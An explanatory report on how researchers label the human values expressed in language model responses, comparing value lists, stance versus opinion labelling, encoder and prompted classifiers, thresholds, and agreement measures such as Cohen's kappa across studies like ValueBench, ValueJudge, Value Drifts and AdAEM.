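# Classifying the human values expressed in language model responses: what to label and how to combine the labels

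## What a value label on a response says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write text that weighs competing human concerns, like freedom and safety, custom and novelty, or personal success and the welfare of others. A value label marks a response as expressing a particular human value, such as security or tradition. People can attach the labels by hand, but for thousands of responses researchers use a value classifier, a model that identifies the values a text expresses.

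Most people who label model output want to compare models. Yao and colleagues (2026), who presented the measurement method *AdAEM* at ICLR, want to compare how far models depart from what people intend, how well they adapt to different cultures and which biases they have. They also want to track these differences as new models appear. A developer can use the same labels to see how a round of training changed a model, or to check the model's output against the company's published principles.

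### What counts as a value

The usual starting point is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values*, which defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. An attitude is narrower, since it concerns a specific action, object or situation. Someone's view of a law on working hours is an attitude, while the independence they prize is a value because it affects their views on schooling and marriage as much as on work. How people rank their values also matters, because nearly everyone cares about safety to some degree but people differ in what they will give up for it. Schwartz (2022) adds that an attitude usually has implications for several values, and that the trade-off among them guides it.

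Someone could answer the question "Should people be allowed to work beyond legal hours for higher pay?" by appealing to any of Schwartz's ten basic values.

| Value | Goal | A reason that appeals to it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | People should decide for themselves how long they work |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | A demanding project beats a fixed routine |
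| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Evenings are for enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Ambitious people should have the chance to excel |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Extra pay brings wealth and standing |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Exhausted drivers cause accidents |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that harm others or break social rules | The law sets a limit and people should keep to it |
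| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | The weekly day of rest is a custom worth keeping |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to one | The money helps a parent look after the family |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Without a limit, employers will exploit those least able to refuse |

Half of these reasons favour longer hours and half oppose them, and several would serve the other side with a little rewording.

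Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a wedge), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have similar motives. Achievement is beside power, for example, because personal success tends to raise a person's standing. Values far apart on the circle conflict. Pursuing novelty undermines old customs, and pursuing one's own success can get in the way of helping others.

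Two axes summarise the arrangement. The first runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The second runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations.

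The circle also implies that if an attitude correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the values between them should fall steadily from the first to the second in both directions round the circle. Schwartz examined how more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3 answered the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave high priority to tradition and conformity tended to disagree, while those who gave high priority to hedonism and universalism tended to agree. Responses to this one statement were therefore related to at least four values, and a person's agreement alone was not enough to tell whether it came from valuing pleasure or tolerance.

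Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, splitting security, for example, into personal and societal security. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) supports this finer division with data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Much of the labelled text now in use follows the 19-value division.

### Several labels, or none

Since one text can appeal to several values, value labelling is normally a multi-label task, in which the classifier decides yes or no separately for each value on the list. In Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023* (2023), a competition for value classifiers, each argument has a row of 20 columns (the 19 refined values and one extra, objectivity), with a 1 for each value the argument draws on. One argument opposes a ban on school prayer on the grounds that a student who wants to pray should be free to, as long as it does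 not interfere with classes. Its row has four 1s, for self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, tradition, and the part of universalism that covers equality and justice. Another argument, that public defenders should be mandatory because some people cannot afford a lawyer, has a single 1, for the same part of universalism.

The school prayer row is correctly labeled with both self-direction and tradition, even though they lie on opposing sides of the circle. According to Schwartz, people cannot pursue competing values in a single act, but a sentence can easily appeal to two of them, and a text about a hard choice often does.

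A label of zero for every value can also be correct, because much ordinary prose expresses no value that a reader could identify. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that identified value content in only about a third of texts. For *ValuesML*, their collection of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, they therefore chose articles that seemed likely to contain some.

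A single zero is harder to interpret. The *ValuesML* annotators could give a sentence several values, but their training encouraged them to choose the dominant one in ambiguous cases, so a missing label can mean that the value was present but secondary. Automatic scorers differ far more in how often they assign several values. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) ran five of them on the same free-text answers from language models, and the share of answers with more than one value ranged from 0.3% to 95.7% depending on the scorer. A few borderline texts can't explain a gap that wide. The presence or absence of a label is therefore one scorer's finding under one set of rules.

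### Mention, support and disposition

Suppose a response on the overtime question carries the label "self-direction". The label could mean that the response brings up people's freedom to choose (*mention*) or that it treats this freedom as worth having (*support*). A label on a response cannot establish the model's *disposition*, which is whether it tends to favour self-direction over other values, whatever the question.

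A text that criticises a value mentions it without supporting it. For example, "The weekly day of rest is an outdated custom" is about tradition but opposes it. Chetvergov and colleagues refuse to average scores for the presence of a value with scores for support, because criticism can be strong evidence that a value is present and negative evidence that it is supported. Other researchers build this difference into the scale. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), a judge model picks one of five labels for a response, from "Strongly Opposes" to "Strongly Aligns", and its instructions allow for values that the response implies without naming. The middle label, "Neutral", covers any response that neither supports nor opposes the value. A response that never touches on tradition and one that discusses it even-handedly would both get this label, so the scale measures support but doesn't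 always show whether a value was mentioned.

A second distinction in the data, between attained and constrained values, resembles support for a value but differs from it. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) first asks whether a sentence refers to a value, and then whether the sentence presents that value as attained or constrained. *ValuesML*, the source of the competition's texts, has the same second layer. Coding whether a sentence framed a value positively or negatively was also considered, but dropped after attainment proved more informative in pilot tests. *ValuesML* gives the example of a policy that one writer presents as ensuring freedom and democracy (universalism attained) and another as a threat to our safety (security constrained). The second writer's complaint depends on security being worth having, so reading "constrained" as "opposed" would mislabel many critics as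 opponents of the values they are defending.

It is harder to show that a model is disposed towards a value than that one of its responses supports it. By Schwartz's definition, a value holds across situations and is ranked among other values, but a response belongs to one situation and may not require a choice between values. A model may write about safety because the question raised it or because the user asked for an argument in its favour. Knowing the right answers is also weak evidence of a disposition. In *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), two models had implausibly high scores on questionnaires and judgement tasks, but much lower scores on what they generated in response to prompts.

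Chetvergov and colleagues gave models the same situations and asked them to rate possible responses one at a time, to choose between two responses, and to write their own answer. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between pairs, a different response won all eight comparisons. Its own answer dealt with legal options, safety and regaining control. Across the 17 model configurations with complete data, a model's ranking of the ten values in its ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ranking in its choices and 0.43 with the ranking in its free answers.

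These correlations are positive, so what a model writes gives some information about what it will rate highly or choose. But the figures for free answers depend on the scorer, and no configuration had enough scorable text in all four sets of situations to meet the study's standard for a shared profile. The correlation between free text and the other two formats may therefore be stronger or weaker than 0.43. Either way, it is far too weak for one labelled response to represent a model's disposition.

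*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gives each response two scores, one from 1 to 6 for how far the behaviour complies with a value and one from −2 to +2 for ethical endorsement. The scores are meant to distinguish a model that merely simulates a value from one that consistently endorses it. A single response can't show consistency, so any evidence of it has to come from the 1,440 responses to value conflicts that the study collected from each model.

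Even a well-supported disposition would not be a value in Schwartz's full sense, since he holds that values are closely tied to feeling. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) acknowledges that any values a model has are abstract and hard to observe directly, and uses the model's answers to survey questions instead. Researchers can hope to establish only a tendency in a model's output.

### Stance, direction and opinion

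A response's *stance* is its position on the question asked, which can be yes, no or neutral. *Direction* is whether the text supports or opposes a value it touches on. An *opinion* is one point in the response together with the reason given for it, so a response can contain several opinions.

Papers use the word "stance" both for a position on a question or conclusion and for a direction towards a value, so readers have to check which sense applies. In Touché's 2023 data, it is an argument's position towards a conclusion. The school prayer argument has the stance "against" because it opposes the ban, even though it supports the student's freedom to pray. *ValueBench* (2024) also uses positions on a question. A judge model rates how far each answer leans towards "No" or "Yes" on a scale from 0 to 10, and the tested model's score for a value is the average over the relevant questions. Some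 authors call direction towards a value "valence" instead.

Three short responses to the overtime question show how stance and reasons can diverge.

| Response | Stance | Reason | Value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | People should choose for themselves | Self-direction | Supports |
| B | Yes | The country needs the output to stay safe | Security | Supports |
| C | No | Workers should control their own time | Self-direction | Supports |

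Classifying by stance groups A with B, since both would lift the limit, while classifying by reasons groups A with C. A and C both appeal to people's control over their own lives, but they disagree about whether a legal limit on hours obstructs or protects that control. The stance is enough to identify which policy a model recommends. Identifying which goals it appeals to requires the reasons, though researchers dispute how much better the reasons are as a guide to values.

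Responses with the same stance can differ in direction. A model might answer, "No, because people who set their own hours will work themselves sick." This response takes the same stance as C, but its reason supports security, in the form of health, and counts against leaving the choice to workers. A classifier that records only which values a text mentions could still mark it for self-direction and group it with A and C, even though it rejects their central claim.

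## How a value classifier is built

The builder of a value classifier has to choose the list of values, the labels for training or testing, the model that processes the text, the form of the output, and how strong the evidence must be to assign a label. Two classifiers that differ in only one of these choices can label the same response differently.

### The list of values

Most builders start from a fixed list, usually Schwartz's ten values or the 19 of the refined theory. Each value then has a published definition, and researchers can compare the labels on model output with survey results from people. But the classifier can only find values on the list. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, has gaps. It covers trust in the World Health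 Organization, but it can't cover every institution or technology.

The alternative is open-ended extraction, in which a language model names the values in a text without choosing from a list. One answer to the overtime question might yield "worker autonomy", another "personal freedom" and a third "freedom of contract". Thousands of texts produce many near-duplicates, so researchers cluster the names by meaning and label each cluster. Clustering the clusters produces a hierarchy, with a few broad values at the top and many specific ones below. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, built such a hierarchy from real conversations with a language model.

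Free naming captures values that no theorist listed, but it leaves the names without definitions. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,302 values that Claude expresses in real conversations. A researcher posting as Tim on the forum LessWrong gave the whole list to a language model and asked it to merge similar names, which left 2,940. Names such as "legal justice" were still hard to interpret without reading the questions attached to them. In one of those questions, a volunteer asked how to recover deleted files that might identify a child abuser. The model refused and recommended experts who could collect the evidence in a form admissible in court. A grader gave this answer 2 out of 6 for "legal justice", but it could as easily have earned a 5, since admissible evidence serves legal justice. Without a definition, nobody can say which score is right. Before using the values in a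 further test, Tim had Claude write a description of each one, adding the definitions that a fixed list has from the start.

Friedman and colleagues extract whole statements instead of names. Statements have the advantage of showing what the text claims about its subject. Three annotators wrote out the themes in 512 paragraphs and classed each theme as an observation, an evaluation or an agenda. For example, "Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns" is an agenda. The researchers then fine-tuned two small language models on 480 of the paragraphs. In a small test on the remaining 32, human judges did no better than chance at telling the models' themes from those written by people. The models also record whether a theme belongs to the author or to someone the author mentions. Even so, the researchers warn against attributing the extracted values to a text's author and treat them only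 as plausible implications of the text.

### Human labels and Cohen's kappa

Builders need texts that people have already labelled, either to fine-tune a model or to test a prompted one. Touché's arguments and the *ValuesML* sentences serve both purposes.

Combining datasets gives more examples but can lose information. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) merges a dataset that marks whether a text supports or opposes a value with one that marks only whether the value is present. To make the labels match, it counts both support and opposition as presence. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) similarly merges the "attained" and "constrained" labels in *ValuesML* into a single positive label.

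Two annotators will often disagree about values, so researchers measure how closely their labels match. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this is misleading when a value is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 out of 100 responses for tradition, but only five responses are marked by both. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%, even though each found no tradition in half of the responses the other marked.

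Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of cases where the annotators agree, and C is the share where they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. In the example, both would say yes by chance in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and no in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so C is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

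If both annotators give every text the same label, C equals 1 and the formula divides by zero, so kappa is undefined. This happened in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), where two annotators checked 202 rewritten scenarios and agreed every time on one of the criteria.

Some builders use language models to produce the labels as well. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) took the majority vote of three model judgements for each of the 19 values. This is cheap and can correct occasional errors, but not those that all three judgements share.

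### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a language model that converts a text into numbers representing its content, instead of writing a reply. To turn an encoder into a value classifier, researchers add an output for each value and fine-tune the model on arguments or sentences that people have labelled, adjusting it until its outputs come close to those labels. For a new text, the classifier produces a separate probability for each value, such as 0.81 for self-direction and 0.64 for security. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, so a text can receive several labels or none.

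Encoders have difficulty detecting rare values. Yeste and Rosso worked with about 74,000 *ValuesML* sentences, in which societal security is common but humility and hedonism hardly appear. An encoder that almost never predicts hedonism will still label it correctly in nearly every sentence, so training does little to improve its ability to recognize hedonism.

For this reason, researchers usually report an F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores across values, so rare values count as much as common ones. The best combination of encoders in Yeste and Rosso's study reached a macro-F1 of only 0.33, though this beat the previous best of about 0.28.

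They also tried a gate, a first classifier that filters out sentences expressing no value. It did this fairly well, with an F1 of 0.74, but adding it before the value classifier did not improve the results. If the gate wrongly removes a sentence, the value classifier cannot detect any of the 19 values in it.

### Prompted language models

A builder can instead write instructions for a general-purpose language model. In the simplest design, the builder gives the model the value definitions, the text to label and the name of one value, and asks whether the text expresses that value, yes or no. With ten values, each response takes ten calls, so labelling 10,000 responses takes 100,000 calls. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also uses one target value per call, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but has the judge give a grade instead of a yes or no.

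Other builders ask about every value in one prompt, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do to score all 19 values. This saves money, but the label for one value may depend on which other values are in the prompt.

Prompted models need no training labels, and switching to another list of values only requires rewriting the prompt. An encoder usually needs newly labelled texts and retraining for the same change. However, small prompted models haven't done well against encoders. In *Value FULCRA* (2023), the encoder DeBERTa-large stood out at classifying values in model responses, even compared with the much larger language model Llama 2 7B. Yeste and Rosso likewise found that language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters trailed their encoders. Neither result shows how encoders compare with the far larger models now used as judges.

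CLAVE, a method from 2024, combines a large model with a small fine-tuned one. According to *Value Compass Benchmarks*, which uses CLAVE, large commercial models are biased towards common values and adapt poorly to unfamiliar value systems, while small tuned models struggle when a value appears in unexpected wording. CLAVE therefore uses the large model to handle varied wording by describing the response as a general concept, such as "Encourage human to succeed". The small model, fine-tuned to learn a particular value system, then matches that concept to a value on the list, in this case achievement.

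### Presence, direction and intensity

Suppose a response to the overtime question contains the sentence "Security is too often an excuse for control." A presence-only classifier labels it "security" because it mentions security, and readers can easily mistake that label for support.

Other forms of output handle the sentence differently:

| Output | Possible labels | Likely label for security |
|---|---|---|
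| Presence only | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Presence, then direction | Absent, −1, 0 or +1 | −1 |
| Intensity of presence | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 1 |
| Intensity of support | −2 to +2 | −1 or −2 |

The table also shows that a finer scale is not enough. Poole and Jahanbakhsh score how central a value is to a text, from 0 to 1. Security is as central to this complaint as it would be to a defence of border controls, so the two texts would get similar scores for security.

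Even the label −1 is open to dispute. The sentence is an attack on people who use security as a pretext, but the writer may care about real safety as much as anyone. The writer also seems to defend people's freedom to run their own lives but never mentions that freedom, so a classifier that looks for explicit evidence would miss self-direction.

Borenstein and colleagues separate presence from direction by training two encoders. The first, which they call the relevance model, takes the name of a value and a Reddit post and estimates the probability that the post expresses the value. It runs ten times per post, once for each value. Whenever the probability is above 0.5, the second encoder estimates whether the post supports or opposes that value. They call this encoder the stance model, but it measures what this report calls direction.

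Their results show why the second model is useful. On presence alone, r/atheism is among the highest-scoring forums for tradition, along with r/religion and r/AskAPriest, because all three discuss religion. Adding direction let the researchers report, for instance, that forums for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy were strongly negative towards conformity.

Direction is hard to label. Two annotators who judged 200 posts and comments reached a kappa of only 0.47 and settled the final labels by discussion. Against those labels, the direction model had an F1 of 0.72, but this test left out posts that the annotators considered neutral or unrelated to the value. The researchers had also trained the model only on examples that supported or opposed a value, so it has no neutral category. When a post discusses tradition even-handedly, or the relevance model has wrongly flagged it, the direction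 model still scores it on a scale from opposition to support, and a score near zero may reflect only the model's uncertainty.

Intensity scores add to a label by showing how strongly a response expresses the value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* uses GPT-4o to assign compliance scores. On a standard values questionnaire, these scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with the tested models' own ratings, but this comparison doesn't test whether human readers would agree with the scores.

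Scores from different methods are not interchangeable either. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) compares its own scores, which run from −1 to 1, with questionnaire scores from 0 to 1 and *ValueBench* scores from 0 to 10. A score of 0.5 is three-quarters of the way up the first scale, halfway up the questionnaire scale and near the bottom of the *ValueBench* scale. When Rakshit and colleagues asked models which values they would encourage, the wording of the prompt also affected intensity more than direction.

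A builder can avoid scales by comparing responses. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* includes a second prompt for choosing which of two responses to the same question expresses the target value more clearly, with ties allowed. This ranks the responses without measuring how strongly either expresses the value, so the winner may still express it only faintly.

### Thresholds

A value becomes a label only if the encoder's probability for it passes a threshold. Borenstein and colleagues use 0.5 for all ten values, which suits common values better than rare ones. If only one training sentence in a hundred expresses hedonism, the encoder learns to give hedonism low probabilities. A sentence about enjoying life might then get a probability of 0.3, which is well above the usual level for hedonism but still below the threshold.

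Builders can instead choose a threshold for each value. They run the encoder on labelled texts held out from training, try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1. Papers often call this calibration, but strictly speaking, a model is calibrated when, for example, 70% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct.

The choice of thresholds can matter more than the design of the model. Yeste and Rosso's *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), a later study on the same sentences, tested the detection of two broad groups of values, one focused on oneself and the other on other people. Tuning the thresholds raised macro-F1 on this task from 0.41 to 0.57. Using broad groups of values as a gate for the individual values brought no consistent gain.

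A lower threshold finds more true cases but also produces more false ones, and when a value is rare, the false ones soon outnumber the true ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 responses express hedonism, and a classifier finds 80 of them. If it also wrongly labels 5% of the other 9,900 (its false positive rate), it adds 495 false labels. Only 80 of the 575 responses labelled "hedonism", or 14%, then actually express it.

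A prompted model that answers yes or no also has a threshold, set by the wording of the prompt. Rakshit and colleagues instruct their model to leave out a value unless it is 80% certain that the value is a main driver of the advice, while the judge in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also counts implied values. Such wording may partly explain why the scorers compared by Chetvergov and colleagues differed so much in how often they assigned several values. Unlike a numerical cut-off, an instruction to be 80% certain has no guaranteed effect, because the model's certainty may not match its accuracy.

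### ValueJudge

Rakshit and colleagues built a prompted classifier, *ValueJudge*, to check whether models act on the values they endorse. They first asked models which of Schwartz's ten values they would encourage when advising someone with a dilemma. The models then wrote the advice, and *ValueJudge* labelled the values in it.

The classifier works in two steps. In the detection step, GPT-4.1-mini receives the text with definitions of all ten values and lists the values present. A value counts only if removing it would change the final recommendation. The definitions are deliberately narrow. Almost all advice involves making a choice, so self-direction requires advice that stresses independent judgement. Benevolence requires putting a particular friend, relative or other close person first, so a kind tone is not enough.

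In the scoring step, the larger model GPT-4.1 scores each detected value +1 if the final recommendation favours acting on it, −1 if the recommendation favours acting against it, and 0 if the text discusses the value without supporting either. The prompt instructs the model to choose 0 when unsure between +1 and 0. Values that the detection step did not find stay marked as absent, separate from values scored 0.

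The sentence about security as an excuse for control recommends nothing, so it should receive no label, or at most a 0. If the response then concludes that the legal limit should go, security gets −1. The direction depends on what the response finally recommends, not on how it describes each value before that. For example, the answer "People's freedom to choose matters a great deal, but tired drivers kill, so keep the limit" would get −1 for self-direction because it recommends restricting choice, even though it treats freedom as worth having.

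To measure agreement on these labels, two annotators independently labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o. Their kappa over the full set of labels (absent, −1, 0 and +1) was 0.81. For presence alone, kappa is 0.75 in the paper's main text and 0.81 in its appendix. The appendix figure is more plausible. Adding direction can't raise the annotators' raw agreement, because any disagreement about presence is also a disagreement about the full label. It can still raise kappa, because chance agreement falls as the number of labels grows. But for annotators with similar labelling habits, a rise from 0.75 to 0.81 would require finding about five or more of the ten values in the average text, which is unlikely under such narrow definitions.

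Agreement between *ValueJudge* and people was lower, with a kappa of about 0.62. The paper is inconsistent about this test as well. The main text gives a sample of 240 examples, while the appendix describes 160 responses and reasoning steps from GPT-4o-mini, for which the two annotators agreed on a single set of labels. If the appendix is right, the 0.62 and the 0.81 come from different texts, so the difference between them only roughly measures how far the judge falls short of a human annotator. The researchers had also revised the value definitions to make the judge agree more with their annotators, so it might agree less with people who had no part in that process.

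## Two procedures: labelling the stance and labelling the opinions

*ValueJudge* examines the whole response but takes the direction of each value from the final recommendation. Stance-based labelling uses only the recommendation. The researcher picks a question whose answer should reveal a value, and a judge model rates only how close the response is to a yes or a no. In opinion-based labelling, the researcher ignores the yes or no and looks for values in the reasons given.

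### From questionnaire item to value score

The stance procedure in *ValueBench* starts from 44 psychological questionnaires covering 453 "values", which here include personality traits and beliefs about the world. A questionnaire item is a first-person statement, such as "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life", and people normally rate how much they agree with it. Each item is labelled 1 if agreeing with it endorses the value, or −1 if agreeing opposes it.

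The researchers turn the items into a score in five steps:

1. A language model rewrites the statement as a yes/no question that a user might ask when seeking advice. The statement above might become "Should I keep to a clearly structured way of life?" A yes to the question has to mean the same as agreement with the statement.
2. The tested model answers the question in its own words.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, receives the question and the answer and rates how far the answer leans towards "No" (0) or "Yes" (10).
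4. For an item labelled −1, the researchers replace the score with 10 minus the score.
5. They average the scores of all the items for a value.

Suppose a questionnaire has three items for security, and the third is reversed. If the judge rates the answers 8, 6 and 3, the third score becomes 7 and the model's score for security is (8 + 6 + 7) / 3 = 7.

The judge's task is simple because the psychologists who wrote the item already assigned it to security, so the judge never has to identify a value.

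*ValueBench* argues against the alternative of giving the model the original questionnaire and having it rate its own agreement, because users rarely ask a chatbot to rate itself. They do ask it "Should I do this?", sometimes treating it as a tutor or therapist. Chatbots also tend to refuse to rate themselves, saying that an AI has no personal traits. When a model does rate itself, the rating can conflict with the advice it gives.

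Rewriting the items, though, turns a statement about what someone enjoys into a question about what someone else should do. A model might recommend a structured life on the assumption that people who ask such questions are struggling with disorder, even if its responses elsewhere would give structure little weight. Psychologists tested the original statements on people, and those results may not apply to advice questions put to a model.

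### A yes/no judge in 2026

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) used much the same procedure to study groups of models that read one another's answers. Measuring how far a change in the values one model expresses spreads to the others required a value score for every answer.

Their questions cover the 56 values in an older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey. Each value has ten questions. Answering yes endorses the value in seven of them and rejects it in the other three. One set of language model prompts generated the questions, and another model checked that each pointed in the intended direction. The tested models answered in at most 50 words. The judge then wrote a short explanation and gave a rating from 0 to 10.

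Liu and colleagues gave the judge five worked examples to anchor the scale. In one, the question is "Is maintaining inner harmony unnecessary for my personal growth?" and the answer calls inner harmony essential, so the rating is 0, a clear no. Because a yes would reject inner harmony, the rating would be reversed and counted as 10 in the value's average. Another answer recommends originality but warns that it can lead to isolation, and gets 7. An answer that weighs the relief of having no direction in life against the uncertainty it brings gets 4.

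These examples show that the scale partly measures how much an answer hedges. A model that qualifies all its advice will score near the middle on every value, even if it consistently favours some of them.

Reversed questions are meant to offset another habit, the tendency to say yes to everything. With equal numbers of positive and reversed questions, a model that always gave a firm yes would score 5 on every value. With seven positive and three reversed questions, it scores (7 × 10 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 7, and a model that always said no would score 3. The uneven split offsets the habit only partly.

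The scores also depend on whether each question's direction is correct, that is, whether a yes endorses or rejects the value as intended. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers check the direction of 168 of the 560 questions, with three people judging each one. The majority agreed with the intended direction about 87% of the time. Where the direction is wrong, a firm yes scores 0 instead of 10, the largest possible error.

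One of the four sample questions in the paper appears to contain this mistake. "Do you feel the need to control others?" belongs to the value "social power", and the table marks yes as a rejection of that value. But Schwartz defines power partly as control over people, so yes should count as endorsing it. If the dataset has the same marking, a model that firmly denies any wish to control others gets 10 for social power on that question. People checking the judge's ratings would not catch this, because the judge would have correctly rated the answer as a no.

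### Support, neutral and oppose

A stance judge can also use categories instead of a scale. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of the same models to find the stage of training at which a model's positions change. They used 550 questions, 50 for each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, taken from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries.

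Each version answered every question five times. GPT-4o received the question, one answer and the name of the topic, and labelled the answer's stance on the topic as support, neutral or oppose. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each label, not just the label it chose. They averaged these probabilities over the five answers and then over the 50 questions, which gave each topic a profile such as 0.5 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.2 oppose.

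The profile combines variation between a model's answers with GPT-4o's uncertainty about each answer. A support score of 0.5 could come from a model that clearly supports immigration in half of its answers and opposes or avoids the issue in the rest, or from answers so ambiguous that GPT-4o was only half sure that each one expressed support.

The labels in *Value Drifts* record a response's stance on the topic, not its answer to the question. A yes to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is labelled "oppose" because the topic is immigration. The judge, GPT-4o, makes this reversal as it labels, whereas *ValueBench* makes it by subtracting the score from 10. Nobody has to mark the direction of each question, but the judge has more to work out, and the result depends on how clearly the topic is named.

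It is clear enough what it means to support "immigration" or the "death penalty", but support for "family and relationship values" is ambiguous. When Bhatia and colleagues generated training examples, they specified that supporting this topic meant accepting non-traditional relationships and opposing it meant defending traditional family structures. The prompt for their judge, GPT-4o, includes only the topic's name, so GPT-4o could reasonably label a response praising traditional marriage as support when their definition makes it opposition.

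The neutral label also covers very different responses. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats that they used as training data. About 62% resembled refusals, and 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. A balanced discussion that appeals to half the values on Schwartz's list may therefore get the same label as a refusal that gives no reasons.

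In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues call a model's profile on a topic its "value", so a model can have a pro-immigration value. In Schwartz's terms, this is an attitude. To infer a value such as universalism from support for immigration, a researcher needs some link between the two. *ValueBench* takes that link from its questionnaires, while *Value Drifts* identifies only the position.

### The case for labelling the stance

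Stance labels are attractive mainly because each one requires a single, fairly simple judgement. Anyone who can follow an argument about immigration can usually tell which side a response takes without learning ten definitions. Two of the *Value Drifts* researchers checked GPT-4o's labels for 100 responses and reported 92% agreement. When they repeated the labelling with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25,000 responses, the two models chose the same label 93% of the time.

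People also agree closely with one another on the 0–10 scale. When Liu and colleagues had two annotators rate 224 answers, the weighted kappa was 0.95. This measure penalises large differences more than small ones. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the annotators' was 0.83. The judge's ratings varied most where the wording included negations, which is a particular concern for reversed questions.

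Judging a value directly seems to be harder. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a different paper despite the similar name, had several language models rate how strongly texts expressed a value, from −10 to 10. For the same text and value, the ratings ranged from strongly negative to positive. Liu and colleagues used different texts, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two tasks. But the disagreement is what we would expect if models recognise a "yes" answer more reliably than a value such as universalism.

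A stance label also requires only one judgement per response, and it always has a direction. A score of 9 for security counts in favour of security and a score of 1 counts against it, so there is no need for a second classifier to tell support from criticism.

However, the checks cover only the stance, for example whether a response leans towards yes. Before the model wrote anything, the researcher had already decided that yes expresses the value, and even perfect agreement about stances wouldn't test that decision.

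### Three opinions and thirty judgements

*AdAEM* uses questions about contested issues, such as overtime, which people can answer by appealing to many different values. It therefore has to identify the values in the response itself.

They ask each model for its stance (yes, no or neutral), then for three key points, ordered from most to least important, with a short justification for each. The paper gives a limit of 250 words per point, although the prompt's wording seems to apply the limit to the whole list.

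Each point and its justification form one opinion. The format already separates the opinions, so the researchers can extract them without using a model to find the boundaries. They then remove formatting such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

GPT-4o then labels each opinion one value at a time, answering "Yes" or "No" to whether the opinion reflects that value. A response that says yes to longer hours might produce these labels:

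| Opinion | Values marked "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Personal choice: adults should decide for themselves how long they work | Self-direction |
| Family income: overtime pay helps parents provide for their children | Benevolence |
| Rest breaks: compulsory breaks would still prevent accidents | Security |

Producing the three labels took 30 judgements, 27 of which were "No". The full *AdAEM* set has 12,310 questions, so labelling one model's answers to all of them would take 369,300 judgements, compared with 12,310 for a stance judge.

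The response is labelled with every value found in at least one of its opinions. The opinions' order of importance doesn't affect the labels, so a value found only in the third opinion counts as much as one found in the first.

The researchers collect the stance, but GPT-4o labels the opinions without being given the stance or the question. This prevents it from, for example, labelling an opinion as achievement just because it came with support for longer hours. It also means that each opinion has to make sense by itself. "Safety: tired drivers cause accidents" does, but in "Fairness: it would hurt them most", it is unclear what "it" and "them" refer to.

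The prompt also does not specify whether an opinion that criticises a value "reflects" it. Like any label that records only whether a value is present, a "Yes" would not show that the opinion criticises the value.

### Opinions in existing text

Researchers who want to label text that already exists can't ask the writer for three key points. Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), the method in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, uses a language model to find the opinions instead. The paper applies GPV first to blog posts and then to language model output.

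They call the units "perceptions" because the method assumes that what people notice reflects what they care about. When considering plans for a new park, someone who values pleasure will think of the recreation it offers, while someone who values economic efficiency will think of the cost. A perception is a short statement of such a view, for example "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities."

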